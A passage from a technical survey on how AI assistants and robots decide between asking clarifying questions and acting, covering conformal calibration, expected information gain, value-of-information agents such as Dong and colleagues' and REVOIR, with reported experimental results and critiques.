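All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) considers this assumption less plausible for tasks with several steps. A new kitchen or user can also violate it. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration set in its user's home. Labeling 400 cases took them 1.5 hours for single steps and about 4 hours for longer tasks, which is manageable once but would be tedious to repeat after every change.

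The robot itself can change too. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robot arms that consult a memory of expert demonstrations. When an arm predicts that its next action would be too far from an expert's, it requests the expert's action rather than a clarification. To decide how far is too far, the researchers run whole tasks at many candidate thresholds and keep those with few enough failures to show, with high confidence, that the arm meets its target. From these, they pick the threshold with the fewest requests.

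The expert's corrections then go into the memory. Since this changes how the arm behaves, Liu and colleagues recalibrate with fresh runs after every update. The first calibration met the target in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9% success against a target of 80% in the other. The timing of the questions also helped, since asking equally often at random moments gave a success rate 6.5 points lower on average with one of the three models. However, recalibration requires someone to know that conditions have changed and to supply new test runs.

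### When some mistakes are worse than others

KnowNo counts putting a soda in the wrong drawer as one error, the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The user can adjust only the error rate, so this one setting has to account for both the harm of a mistake and the burden of answering a question, which the value-of-information formula compares directly. A user worried about fires can set the error rate to 1%, but the robot will then also ask more questions about drawers.

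*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) partly fixes this by asking only when the plausible intents call for different actions. *CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate phones, limits the rate of harmful actions instead of all errors, and lets the user set the limit.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives each mistake its own penalty. The robot can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and it picks the option with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one and 1 for asking a needless question. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be ambiguous, the expected penalty is 0.5 for acting and 0.9 for asking, so the robot acts. If the other 10% is instead the chance that the instruction is unsafe, the expected penalty is 2.0 for acting and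 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. Under KnowNo's rule with a cut-off of 0.30, the robot would act in both cases.

Derner calibrated CATWAY and a conformal rule modeled on KnowNo on the same 432 household instructions, then tested them with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On new household instructions, CATWAY's average penalty was 0.28 and the conformal rule's was 0.40. CATWAY also used better probabilities, but a similar conformal rule given the same probabilities still averaged 0.38. The test favors CATWAY because the penalties that guided its decisions also determined the scores. Its lead was statistically significant in only two of the six configurations.

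The lead disappeared when Derner applied both rules, without recalibrating them, to a factory robot and a delivery robot. CATWAY averaged 0.052 and the conformal rule 0.053, even though the conformal guarantee no longer applied. With either rule, the robots carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household and new-robot tests. The new settings were easier for the models, which may be why the choice of rule made so little difference there.

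## Choosing the question that best separates the candidate intents

KnowNo asks its user to pick from the options that remain, which works when there are two bowls on the counter. With dozens of possible intents the list would be too long to read, and the assistant needs a question that rules out many of them at once. The usual way to compare such questions is by expected information gain, the average fall in entropy that the answer will bring. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for choosing experiments, and some researchers now also use it as a training reward. For a question q with possible answers y:

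EIG(q) = H(intent) − Σ p(y) × H(intent | y)

H(intent) is the entropy of the assistant's current belief, and H(intent | y) is the entropy that would remain after answer y.

Eight equally likely intents have 3 bits of entropy. A yes-or-no question that splits them 4 to 4 always leaves four intents, or 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit. A question that splits them 7 to 1 usually leaves seven. The remaining entropy averages 7/8 × 2.81 + 1/8 × 0 = 2.46 bits, so the question gains only 0.54 bits. Three even splits are always enough to identify the right intent, while asking about the intents one by one takes 4.4 questions on average.

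### Writing programs to find a question

A language model can write a plausible question without first working out which possible intents it has to choose between. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) suggests that models are better at producing solutions than at asking good questions, perhaps because their training text contains few clarifying questions. The paper's method therefore has the model write several complete solutions to the request, then uses them to choose the question.

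One of their coding tasks calls for a function that removes every number that occurs "more than once" from a list. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could return [4, 3, 5], keeping one copy of each number, or [3], dropping the repeated numbers. The model writes a set of programs that fit the request. It also writes five candidate questions, each asking what the function should return for a particular input. It then runs every program on every input. If 11 of 20 programs return [4, 3, 5] and the other nine return [3], asking about this input gains 0.99 bits of information. All 20 programs return the same thing for [1, 2, 3], so asking about that input gains nothing. The assistant asks the question that gains the most information, adds the answer to the request as a test that new programs must pass, and repeats the process.

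Kobalczyk and colleagues count each program equally in this calculation and ignore the model's probabilities, which may favor what most people want over what this user wants. If all solutions are equally likely and each one gives a definite answer, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. Questions with more possible answers can provide more information. In the extreme case, the assistant could show the user every solution and ask which one is right, but the user would have to read them all.

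Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested the method on a short version of 20 Questions, in which the model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. Before each question, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and worked out how five candidate questions would divide them. In two baselines, the model reasoned only about the questions. It either wrote a single question or wrote five and picked the one it judged most informative. At the end, the model ranked ten guesses, scoring 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was missing. GPT-3.5 averaged 6.2 with the new method, 5.1 when it picked from five questions by its own judgment and 4.9 with single questions. GPT-4o-mini averaged 6.8, 6.6 and 5.5 in the same order, so its own judgment was nearly as good as the calculation.

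The coding test used 48 simple tasks from HumanEval and 47 harder ones from APPS. A yes-or-no question asked whether a proposed input-output pair was correct, while an open question asked for the output of a given input. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests after four questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Yes-or-no, written directly | Yes-or-no, best of five | Open, written directly | Open, best of five |
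|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| APPS | GPT-3.5 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| APPS | GPT-4o-mini | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Choosing by information gain helped in every row, by 0.3 to 14.8 points. Kobalczyk and colleagues observe that it helps more capable models less. This was true on HumanEval, but on APPS the stronger model gained about 12 points and the weaker one 8 or 9. The room for improvement may matter more than the model's ability. Before any questions, about 70% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were right on HumanEval and about 36% on APPS.

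Part of the improvement probably came from testing the programs rather than from resolving ambiguity. A reference program supplied the answers, so they were always right, and each answer was used as a test to eliminate faulty programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this would help even if the request were clear.

The method also assumes the assistant has already decided to ask. Its formula subtracts a penalty from the information gain, but the experiments give every question the same penalty, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how to tell when a request needs a question and when to stop asking.

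### Unclear answers and looking ahead

An even split is the best choice only if each intent leads to a definite answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the example of guessing a famous person by asking, "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" The answer is hard to predict, so the question looks informative. But it would be just as hard to predict if the assistant already knew who the person was, so it would reveal almost nothing. An equivalent formula for expected information gain makes this visible:

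EIG(q) = H(answer) − Σ p(intent) × H(answer | intent)

In their illustration, the answer to the metal question has an entropy of 0.89 bits, of which 0.88 would remain even if the person were known, so the gain is 0.01 bits. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain, so the gain is 0.80 bits.

Kobalczyk and colleagues' method leaves out the second term. In games of 20 Questions with 100 animals and 100 celebrities as targets, GPT-4o identified 93 animals and 86 celebrities with the full formula, but 88 animals and 64 celebrities without the second term. When it simply wrote its own questions, it identified 45 of each. The second term helped more with celebrities, perhaps because questions about people are more often vague.

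A question can also split the candidates evenly but leave groups that are hard to split further. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the model simulate up to three questions ahead. For each candidate question, the model sorts the remaining possibilities by whether they would lead to a yes or a no, writes follow-up questions for both groups, and repeats the process. The first question is then scored by the expected gains along all these branches. Across 20 Questions, simplified medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting, this raised success rates by an average of 38.1% over prompting the model directly. Looking only one question ahead already worked well, and Hu and colleagues stopped at three because of the expense.

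### Battleship: asking or shooting

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice between asking and acting in a version of Battleship with four ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, a player called the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question, with a limit of 40 shots and 15 questions. A partner called the Spotter, who can see the ships, answers the questions. The hidden board corresponds to the user's intent, and the shots are the actions that the answers should improve.

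There are about a billion possible boards, so the assisted Captain works with a random sample of boards that fit what the shots have revealed, each weighted by its estimated probability. A language model proposes up to ten questions and translates each one into a short Python program. Running the program on every sampled board shows what the answer would be if that board were the true one. The total weight of the boards where the answer is "yes" is p.

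Spotters make mistakes. People in the study answered correctly 92.5% of the time, and the assisted Captain assumes that each answer is wrong with a probability ε of 0.1. After a "yes", it multiplies the weight of every board that agrees by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. One wrong answer therefore makes the true board less likely without eliminating it. The expected information gain becomes:

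EIG(q) = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

Here h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The first term is the uncertainty about the Spotter's answer, and the second is the part caused by the Spotter's mistakes. With this error rate, an even split gains 0.53 bits instead of 1, and a 7-to-1 split gains 0.25 instead of 0.54.

The Captain decides whether to ask by taking the question with the highest information gain and estimating how much the answer would improve the next shot. Suppose the best square now has a 40% chance of a hit. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and the best square would have a 60% chance after "yes" and a 30% chance after "no", the average is 45%. The Captain multiplies this by 0.95, a small discount for the delay, and asks because the result, 42.75%, is more than 40%. If the average were 42%, the discounted value would be 39.9%, and the Captain would shoot.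 The rule is a simple form of the value-of-information calculation, with the discount in place of a penalty for asking, and it considers only the next shot.

Grand and colleagues recorded 126 games by 42 people and had language models play the same 18 boards. The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and a perfect game scores 1. "Assisted" models use the sampled boards to choose their questions and shots. Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o also use them to decide when to ask, but this was too expensive to test with GPT-5.

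| Captain | Targeting score | Shots per game | Questions per game | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 28.3 | 8.2 | 0.35 |
| Program that never asks | 0.614 | 28.8 | 0 | n/a |
| Llama-4-Scout, plain | 0.367 | 30.4 | 14.9 | 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Scout, assisted | 0.764 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 0.450 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, assisted | 0.782 | 20.1 | 15.0 | 0.51 |
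| GPT-5, plain | 0.716 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5, assisted | 0.722 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 0.50 |

With assistance, the two weaker models beat people in about 82% of comparisons on the same board and beat unassisted GPT-5 in 67%. Assistance hardly improved GPT-5, which may already do something similar internally. Later models may need the explicit calculation even less.

Better questions alone improved play only slightly. When Llama-4-Scout used the sampled boards only to choose its questions, the questions' average gain almost doubled, but the model's score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393. When it used the boards only to choose its shots, its score rose to 0.685. The program that never asks questions also chooses its shots this way, and it did as well as people who asked eight questions per game. Good answers help little when a model can't use them, as with Llama 2's translations in the INTENT-SIM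 tests.

The targeting score doesn't penalize questions, so the results don't show that the rule leads to the right number of them. Adding the rule to GPT-4o's other assistance led to 3.4 more questions and one fewer shot per game, which is worthwhile only if a question is much less trouble than a shot.

### When the true intent is missing

Sampling works well in Battleship because a program can generate any legal board. An assistant usually has to get its candidate intents from a language model, which may not generate the user's actual intent.

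Suppose the user from the first example has an intent that isn't among the eight candidates. Three questions that each halve the list have eight possible combinations of answers, and each combination leaves one candidate. Whatever the user answers, the assistant ends up with the wrong intent and an entropy of zero, so the calculation doesn't reveal the mistake.

The calculation can also rule out a question that would have revealed that none of the candidates match the user's intent. If all 20 sampled programs keep one copy of each repeated number, they all return [4, 3, 5] for the same input, so asking the user what that input should return appears to gain nothing. If the assistant had asked anyway, the user could have replied "[3]", which matches none of the programs, and the assistant would have known to write new ones.

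Candidate sets are often incomplete. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) had two models propose up to four interpretations of each of 155 questions about databases. Of the 208 distinct reference results, one model missed 67 and the other missed 62, or about 30% each. The matching rejected queries that returned the right columns in a different order, but accepting any column order matched only 32 of the 453 previously unmatched queries.

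Hu and colleagues tested their method with and without a complete list of possibilities. In troubleshooting, with 153 possible faults, GPT-4 succeeded in 67.3% of cases with the list and 43.5% without it. In one of the medical tests, it succeeded in 97.0% of cases with the list and 49.1% without. That list had only five diseases, so it also made guessing much easier.

The usual remedy is to ask the model for a varied list of candidates. Choudhury and colleagues found that models tend to concentrate on a few candidates and often propose some that contradict earlier answers. Their method requests varied batches, removes the contradictory candidates and gives the rest equal weight. GPT-4o identified 93 of the 100 animals with this method, but only 25 when it relied on its raw guesses.

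Giving every interpretation equal weight helps an assistant consider unusual intents, but it can also make the assistant ask about intents that almost nobody has. For example, a varied list of interpretations for "She's from Boston" might include both Massachusetts and Georgia. With equal weights, asking which one the user means has an expected gain of 1 bit. If the assistant instead puts 98% on Massachusetts, the expected gain is only 0.14 bits.

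### Information that doesn't change the action

Even with a complete list and accurate probabilities, ranking questions by information gain can put a useless question above a useful one. Suppose seven of the eight intents call for the same action and the eighth calls for a different one. If the assistant takes the common action without asking, it is right 87.5% of the time. A question that separates the eighth intent from the others gains only 0.54 bits, but it lets the assistant be right every time. An assistant that maximizes information gain would instead ask a question that splits the intents 4 to 4, which gains 1 bit but doesn't improve accuracy, because the common action is still the best choice in both halves.

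One response is to compare the candidates' results instead of the candidates themselves. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user asks for total revenue without saying whether pending orders count. The completed orders add up to $100, and one order is pending. If the pending order is worth $50, the total is either $150 or $100, and the assistant needs to ask. If it is worth $0, both interpretations give $100 and the question is pointless. Their system, AskWise, asks about a choice only after it finds two candidates that differ in that choice alone and give different results.

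In 120 simulated sales tasks with four unresolved choices each, one system asked about all four every time, and 79% of its questions were irrelevant. AskWise asked 0.8 questions on average and always gave the right answer, though it had a complete list of candidates and a simulated user who always told the truth.

Two interpretations that give the same answer today may give different answers after the data changes. Liang and colleagues took 1,206 pairs of database queries and swapped two values in each database. In 424 pairs, the queries' results matched before the swap but differed afterward. A user who wants a single figure may not care about this difference, but one who plans to run the query every month would.

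Grouping intents by the action they call for also improves the choice of question in the eight-intent example. Separating the eighth intent gains 0.54 bits of information about the action, while the even split gains 0.14, so the assistant picks the useful question. But an assistant that asks whenever the gain is positive would still ask the even-split question. Like entropy, information gain does not account for the stakes. The REVOIR experiments, described below, compare information gain with the value of information.

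## An agent that compares the value of a question with its cost

Dong and colleagues account for the stakes by scoring each question on its value of information. Their agent asks a question only if that value exceeds the cost of asking. The agent needs no extra training because an ordinary language model makes all the estimates.

An earlier system used a similar score to rank questions, but didn't decide whether to ask them. For *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) collected 77,097 posts from three StackExchange forums, where requests for technical help often get a question in reply first. If someone needs help configuring Ubuntu, asking which version they have is useful. The make of their wifi card probably doesn't matter, and asking whether they run one exact version will probably get an unhelpful "no". For each post, Rao and Daumé gathered candidate questions and answers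 from the ten closest matches in their collection. A neural network estimated how likely each answer was and how useful the post would be with that answer added. The system multiplied these two numbers for each answer, then added the results to get the question's expected usefulness.

Experts in Unix administration judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts per post. For 27.7% of the posts, the network's top question was one that at least one expert had picked as the best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar network that scored questions directly and 17.5% for random choice. But the candidates included the question that someone had actually asked, and when Rao and Daumé removed it, the networks no longer differed significantly.

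### One turn of the agent

In Dong and colleagues' medical task, the agent starts with a list of 15 possible diseases. The language model gives each disease a probability, writes five yes-or-no questions, and predicts how a patient with each disease would answer them. The chance of a "yes" is the total probability of the diseases for which the model predicts that answer. The agent then adds each possible answer to the conversation, as if the patient had given it, and has the model estimate the probabilities again.

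Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to irritable bowel syndrome, 0.3 to constipation and 0.2 to appendicitis, and a correct diagnosis has a utility of 10. Diagnosing now has an expected utility of 5. The agent considers asking about diarrhea, which the model predicts only with irritable bowel syndrome, so the probability of a "yes" is 0.5. After a "yes", the probability of irritable bowel syndrome rises to 0.9. After a "no", the probability of constipation rises to 0.6. Diagnosing after the answer has an expected utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5, so the question is worth 2.5. If asking reduces utility by 0.05, the net value is 2.45.

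The agent does this for all five questions, asks the one with the highest net value, and repeats the process using the user's real answer. It stops asking and acts when no question has a positive net value.

A wrong guess earns nothing in this task, so the agent asks a question when it expects the answer to raise the probability of its best guess by more than the cost of asking divided by the reward for a correct guess. At a cost of 0.05, the expected rise must exceed half a percentage point if the reward is 10, or 5 percentage points if the reward is 1.

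### Tasks and baselines

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In the first, the agent identifies one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the second, it diagnoses a patient for a reward of 10, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third, it sees which flights a user chose in five earlier rounds and picks one of three new flights. In the fourth, it shops in a simulated web shop. Dong and colleagues removed details from the shopping requests, so "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" could become "a t-shirt". GPT-4o scored the purchases from 0 to 1.

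They compared the agent with four baselines. The first never asks, and the second asks a fixed number of questions. The third prompts the model to choose when to stop asking and act. The fourth asks until the model's confidence in its best guess reaches a threshold, such as 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

The appendix gives results at costs of 0.01 and 0.05, with the two guessing games combined into one score. The agent had the best score or tied for it in 9 of the 12 combinations of model, task and cost. It did especially well on flights. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, it earned a reward of 0.36 with 1.5 questions on average, the same as the baseline earned with four. In the web shop at a cost of 0.05, however, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the agent's rule and 0.54 when it never asked.

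### The same cost with different stakes

The two guessing games test whether the agent asks more questions when more depends on the answer. The net score in this table is the average reward per game minus the cost of the questions.

| Model | Task | Questions at cost 0.01 | Questions at cost 0.05 | Right at cost 0.05 | Net score at cost 0.05 | Net score if it never asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
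| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Animals | 8.5 | 4.2 | 15% | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Diagnosis | 7.6 | 7.0 | 50% | 4.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | Animals | 11.8 | 11.5 | 74% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | Diagnosis | 8.1 | 8.0 | 78% | 7.40 | 0.60 |

At a cost of 0.05, Gemini asked more questions about diseases than about animals, even though the list of diseases is much shorter. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini asked half as many questions about animals but only 8% fewer about diseases. The agent should respond to the stakes in this way. GPT-4.1 asked more questions about animals at both costs, and the increase hardly changed how many questions it asked.

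The paper also compares single games at a cost of 0.05. In the animal game, the agent that weighs cost stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent with a confidence threshold of 0.9 asked 17 questions and made the same guess. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped after the ninth question and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The agent that weighs cost valued another question at 0.70, continued to the thirteenth, and switched its diagnosis to constipation. The example shows what the rule is meant to do, but Dong and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and GPT-4.1's averages don't follow the same pattern.

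### When questions become expensive

Dong and colleagues also varied the cost of a question for Gemini on the two guessing games. They tried several settings of each baseline and reported the best one at each cost, which favors the baselines.

| Cost per question | Best baseline | Baseline's total | Agent's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
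| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The agent won at the three lower costs and lost at the two higher ones. The abstract's claim of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings" refers to the middle row.

These scores are totals over about 11 games. The paper doesn't state this, but the appendix scores match the sum of ten average animal games and one average medical case, which makes each task worth up to 10 points. The table also fits, because raising the cost per question from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the five-question baseline's score by 2.75, to 0.90, which corresponds to 55 questions, or five in each of 11 games. The lead of 1.36 is therefore about 0.12 per game.

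The appendix also gives different scores from the cost table for the same setting. At a cost of 0.05, it lists 4.05 for Gemini's agent and 3.79 for the best baseline, a lead of only 0.26. It lists 0.70 for never asking, while the cost table lists 0. The agent's loss at a cost of 0.20 may therefore be larger than the cost table shows.

An agent with exact beliefs and calculations would do at least as well on average as one that never asks, since every question it asked would be worth more than its cost. A score below zero suggests that the agent overestimated the value of its questions. At a cost of 0.20 per question, it should still ask about diseases but not about animals, since even seven questions about an animal would cost more than the reward of 1. If Gemini had asked seven questions per patient, kept its accuracy of 50% and guessed every animal without asking anything, its total would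 have been about 3.7.

### Why the estimates are off

A model is calibrated if, for example, its guesses with a stated probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases, perhaps because symptoms are noisy. This difference doesn't explain Gemini's results at a cost of 0.05, where questions about diseases were worth more than their cost and questions about animals were worth less.

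The calibration test covers only the model's current best guess, but the value of a question also depends on the probabilities the model would state after each answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes a related point about models that grade other models' answers. A grader's confidence can track how often the grader is right without tracking how much a check would improve the result.

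If beliefs are consistent, the probability before a question equals the average of the probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the example above, irritable bowel syndrome has a probability of 0.5 before the question about diarrhea. If a "yes" raises it to 0.9, an equally likely "no" must lower it to 0.1. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to test whether language models update their beliefs rationally. Dong and colleagues' agent doesn't enforce it, because the model generates new probabilities after every simulated answer. Suppose a diagnosis has a probability of 0.90 and the model would raise it to 0.92 after either answer to a pointless question. With a reward of 10, the question seems to be worth 0.2, so the agent asks it even if it costs 0.10.

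Some models become more confident after learning nothing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had models guess a city from a series of hints, then replaced a hint with an exchange that added no information, such as "Is this a valid hint?" and "Yes." Llama 3.1 8B's confidence rose from 74% to 85% by one measure. The effect depended on the model and the measure, and in the game 20 Questions, confidence by the same measure tended to fall.

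Random errors also make questions look more valuable than they are. The agent picks the highest of five estimates, which is often the one with the largest upward error.

The agent can greatly overestimate a question's value in the animal game. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-or-no question raises the chance of a right guess from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, so it is worth 0.01. Even with "maybe" as a third answer, it is worth at most 0.02. The agent estimated 0.26 at the start of the example game.

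But this mistake can be useful, because the agent plans only one question ahead. With exact estimates and a cost of 0.05 per question, it would guess at once and earn 0.01 per game, because it would judge a yes-or-no question worth its cost only when fewer than 20 animals were left. Yet seven questions that each halve the list would identify the animal at a total cost of 0.35, for a net score of 0.65. GPT-4.1 earned 0.17 per game by asking questions it would have skipped with exact estimates. Correcting the estimates without also making the agent plan further ahead would lower its score in this game.

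### Correcting the estimates

One correction is to cap the estimated value of a question. In *LAVOIR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) trained a small model to sort customer messages and predict how much each missing detail would raise the probability of the right choice. In one test, the missing details could not change the choice, but with the cost of a question set at 0.02, the model would have asked about them in 93% of conversations. Even when it was at least 99% confident, it typically predicted that the best question would raise the probability by 0.13.

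If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the average probability it gives to the right option is the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. A perfect answer would raise this to 1, so no question can be worth more than

1 − Σ p²

With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is about 0.02. When Yılmaz and colleagues built this limit into the model, the share of conversations with a question fell from 93% to 8.6%. They also tested the model on real customer service conversations in which a human agent had already asked a first question and received a reply. Adding this exchange raised the limited model's accuracy by 8.3 points where it would have asked a question, but made no clear difference where it would not have. Without the limit, the gain was 2.7 points whether or not the model would have asked, so its decision to ask did not predict whether an answer would help.

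The cap can't correct false confidence. On the real conversations, the capped model was wrong in 19% of the cases where it was at least 99% confident, and it asked no clarifying questions in those cases.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address overconfidence in medical diagnosis in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*. Their system estimates the expected loss from diagnosing now, counting both wrong diagnoses and serious diseases left off the list of alternatives. They measure how far the true loss exceeds this estimate on held-out cases and add a safety margin based on the larger errors. The system then compares the corrected loss with the cost of asking more questions, looking several questions ahead. Removing the margin reduced the number of questions per patient from 3.6 to 3.3 and raised the average loss from 0.059 to 0.073. Planning by expected loss instead of entropy reduced the loss by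 21.5%.

Dong and colleagues' agent could also calculate its new beliefs instead of having the model state them again. It already predicts the answer to a question for each disease or animal, so it could use those predictions to reweight the list, as the Battleship Captain does with its sampled boards. The new beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, would then always equal the current ones. The predictions would need to be probabilities, though, because a firm "no" would rule out a disease whenever a patient who had it showed an unusual symptom.

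Newer models may be able to do this calculation themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally break the rules of probability when they update their beliefs in a conversation, but that reasoning and the ability to run code improved their updates drastically. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, so the errors in their experiments may be larger than those of current models.

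### Does the method need tuning?

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Dong and colleagues say the method "requires no hyperparameter tuning", meaning nobody has to adjust its settings by trial and error. By contrast, confidence thresholds did need adjusting in their experiments. On the guessing games, Gemini did best with a threshold of 0.9 when questions cost 0.01 or 0.02, but 0.5 when they cost 0.10. In the web shop, GPT-4.1 did best with 0.9 at the lower cost and 0.7 at the higher one.

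Overconfidence makes thresholds even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested four open models on 20 Questions and found that the models' stated confidence averaged roughly 80% to 90%, depending on the model and prompt, while only 25% to 34% of their guesses were right. With a threshold of 0.7, such models would often stop asking questions far too early.

The agent has no threshold, but someone still has to set the utilities and the cost. Only their ratio matters, since doubling both doesn't change the agent's decisions. Dong and colleagues chose a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.05, which makes one question worth half a percentage point of diagnostic accuracy. Utilities and costs are better settings than a threshold because they have a meaning outside the model. A hospital can debate how many questions a correct diagnosis is worth, and the same cost can be reused for a task with other stakes.

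This advantage depends on accurate estimates. With GPT-4.1 on flights, the agent scored 0.25 when it used the true cost of 0.05 per question. It would have scored 0.28 using a cost of 0.01, because it would have asked more questions. Gemini asked needless questions in the guessing games at a cost of 0.20, and using a higher figure would probably have prevented some of them. If an agent performs better with a cost other than the true one, its designers have a reason to tune the cost it uses like any other setting.

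The experiments also gave the agent information it would lack for an open-ended request. The guessing games came with complete lists of animals and diseases, and the flight task came with three options and eight known features. Dong and colleagues describe the questions as predefined too, although their prompts have the model write new ones on each turn. The agent also treats the tenth question as no more of a burden than the first, even though a user may be losing patience by then.

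## REVOIR: when the user can correct a wrong guess

Dong and colleagues' agent treats its action as final, so a wrong guess earns nothing. In many conversations, though, the user can reply, "No, I meant the other one," and the assistant can try again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this in REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), an agent that compares asking a question with acting and perhaps being corrected. Acting can also yield information, because a correction reveals what the user wants, just as an answer does.

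People often act on a guess and let others correct it. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 dialogues in which one player told another what to build in the video game Minecraft. When a phrase such as "the previous one" could refer to several things, the builder almost always placed the blocks on a best guess. Builders often then asked a question such as "like that?", which let the other player correct them.

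### When a correction is cheaper than a question

In the earlier messy desktop example, the user wants the files sorted with probability 0.8 and deleted with probability 0.2. The right outcome has a value of 1, asking a question subtracts 0.05, and the answer is always reliable. If the assistant gets only one try, sorting now has an expected value of 0.8 and asking first has an expected value of 0.95, so it should ask.

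Now suppose the user can look at the sorted folders and say, "No, I wanted them gone," at a cost of 0.1 for the wait and the typing. The assistant then deletes the files. Sorting now is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, which beats asking. The question is pointless even though a correction costs twice as much, because the user pays for a question every time but for a correction only one time in five. If answers and corrections are both reliable, asking pays only when

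cost of a question < probability of a wrong guess × cost of a correction

Here the correction would have to cost more than 0.25.

If the probabilities are reversed, the user probably wants the files deleted. If the assistant deletes them and is wrong, the correction comes too late and the outcome is worth −5. Deleting is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Sorting the files and waiting for a correction is much safer, at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, but asking is still best at 0.95.

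### Assistance games

REVOIR builds on assistance games, a framework in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person says and does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues and to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Its assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. With a simulated player, the assistant's help cut the player's own building actions from 200 to 158 per house.

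An assistant that solved such a game exactly would ask, act and wait for corrections optimally, but this takes too much computation. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a version in which the two players interact repeatedly, and proved that guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best achievable result is computationally intractable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that existing solvers can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language. REVOIR therefore relies on a language model for its estimates and looks only one step ahead.

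### How REVOIR decides

Suppose a user asks, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The film came out in 1947 and has been remade several times. REVOIR first has the model write up to five possible intents in plain language, such as "The user is asking who played Santa in the 1994 remake." The model then rates how well each intent fits the conversation from 0 to 10, and REVOIR divides each rating by the total to get a weight. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the model's own word probabilities because typos and text length can distort them. But the ratings produce rather even weights. If one intent gets a 10 and the other four get a neutral 5, the first has a weight of only one third.

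The model estimates the value of acting now by writing an answer and rating how well it would serve each intent. The weighted average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the answer's expected reward. The model estimates the value of asking by writing five questions and replying to them as a user with each intent, which gives up to 25 simulated replies. After each reply, REVOIR updates the weights, then writes and rates a new answer. A question's value is the average of these new ratings minus a penalty for the messages.

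If the user can correct the assistant, REVOIR also simulates one correction per intent, and the value of acting becomes:

value of acting = reward now + P(correction) × (average reward after a correction − its cost)

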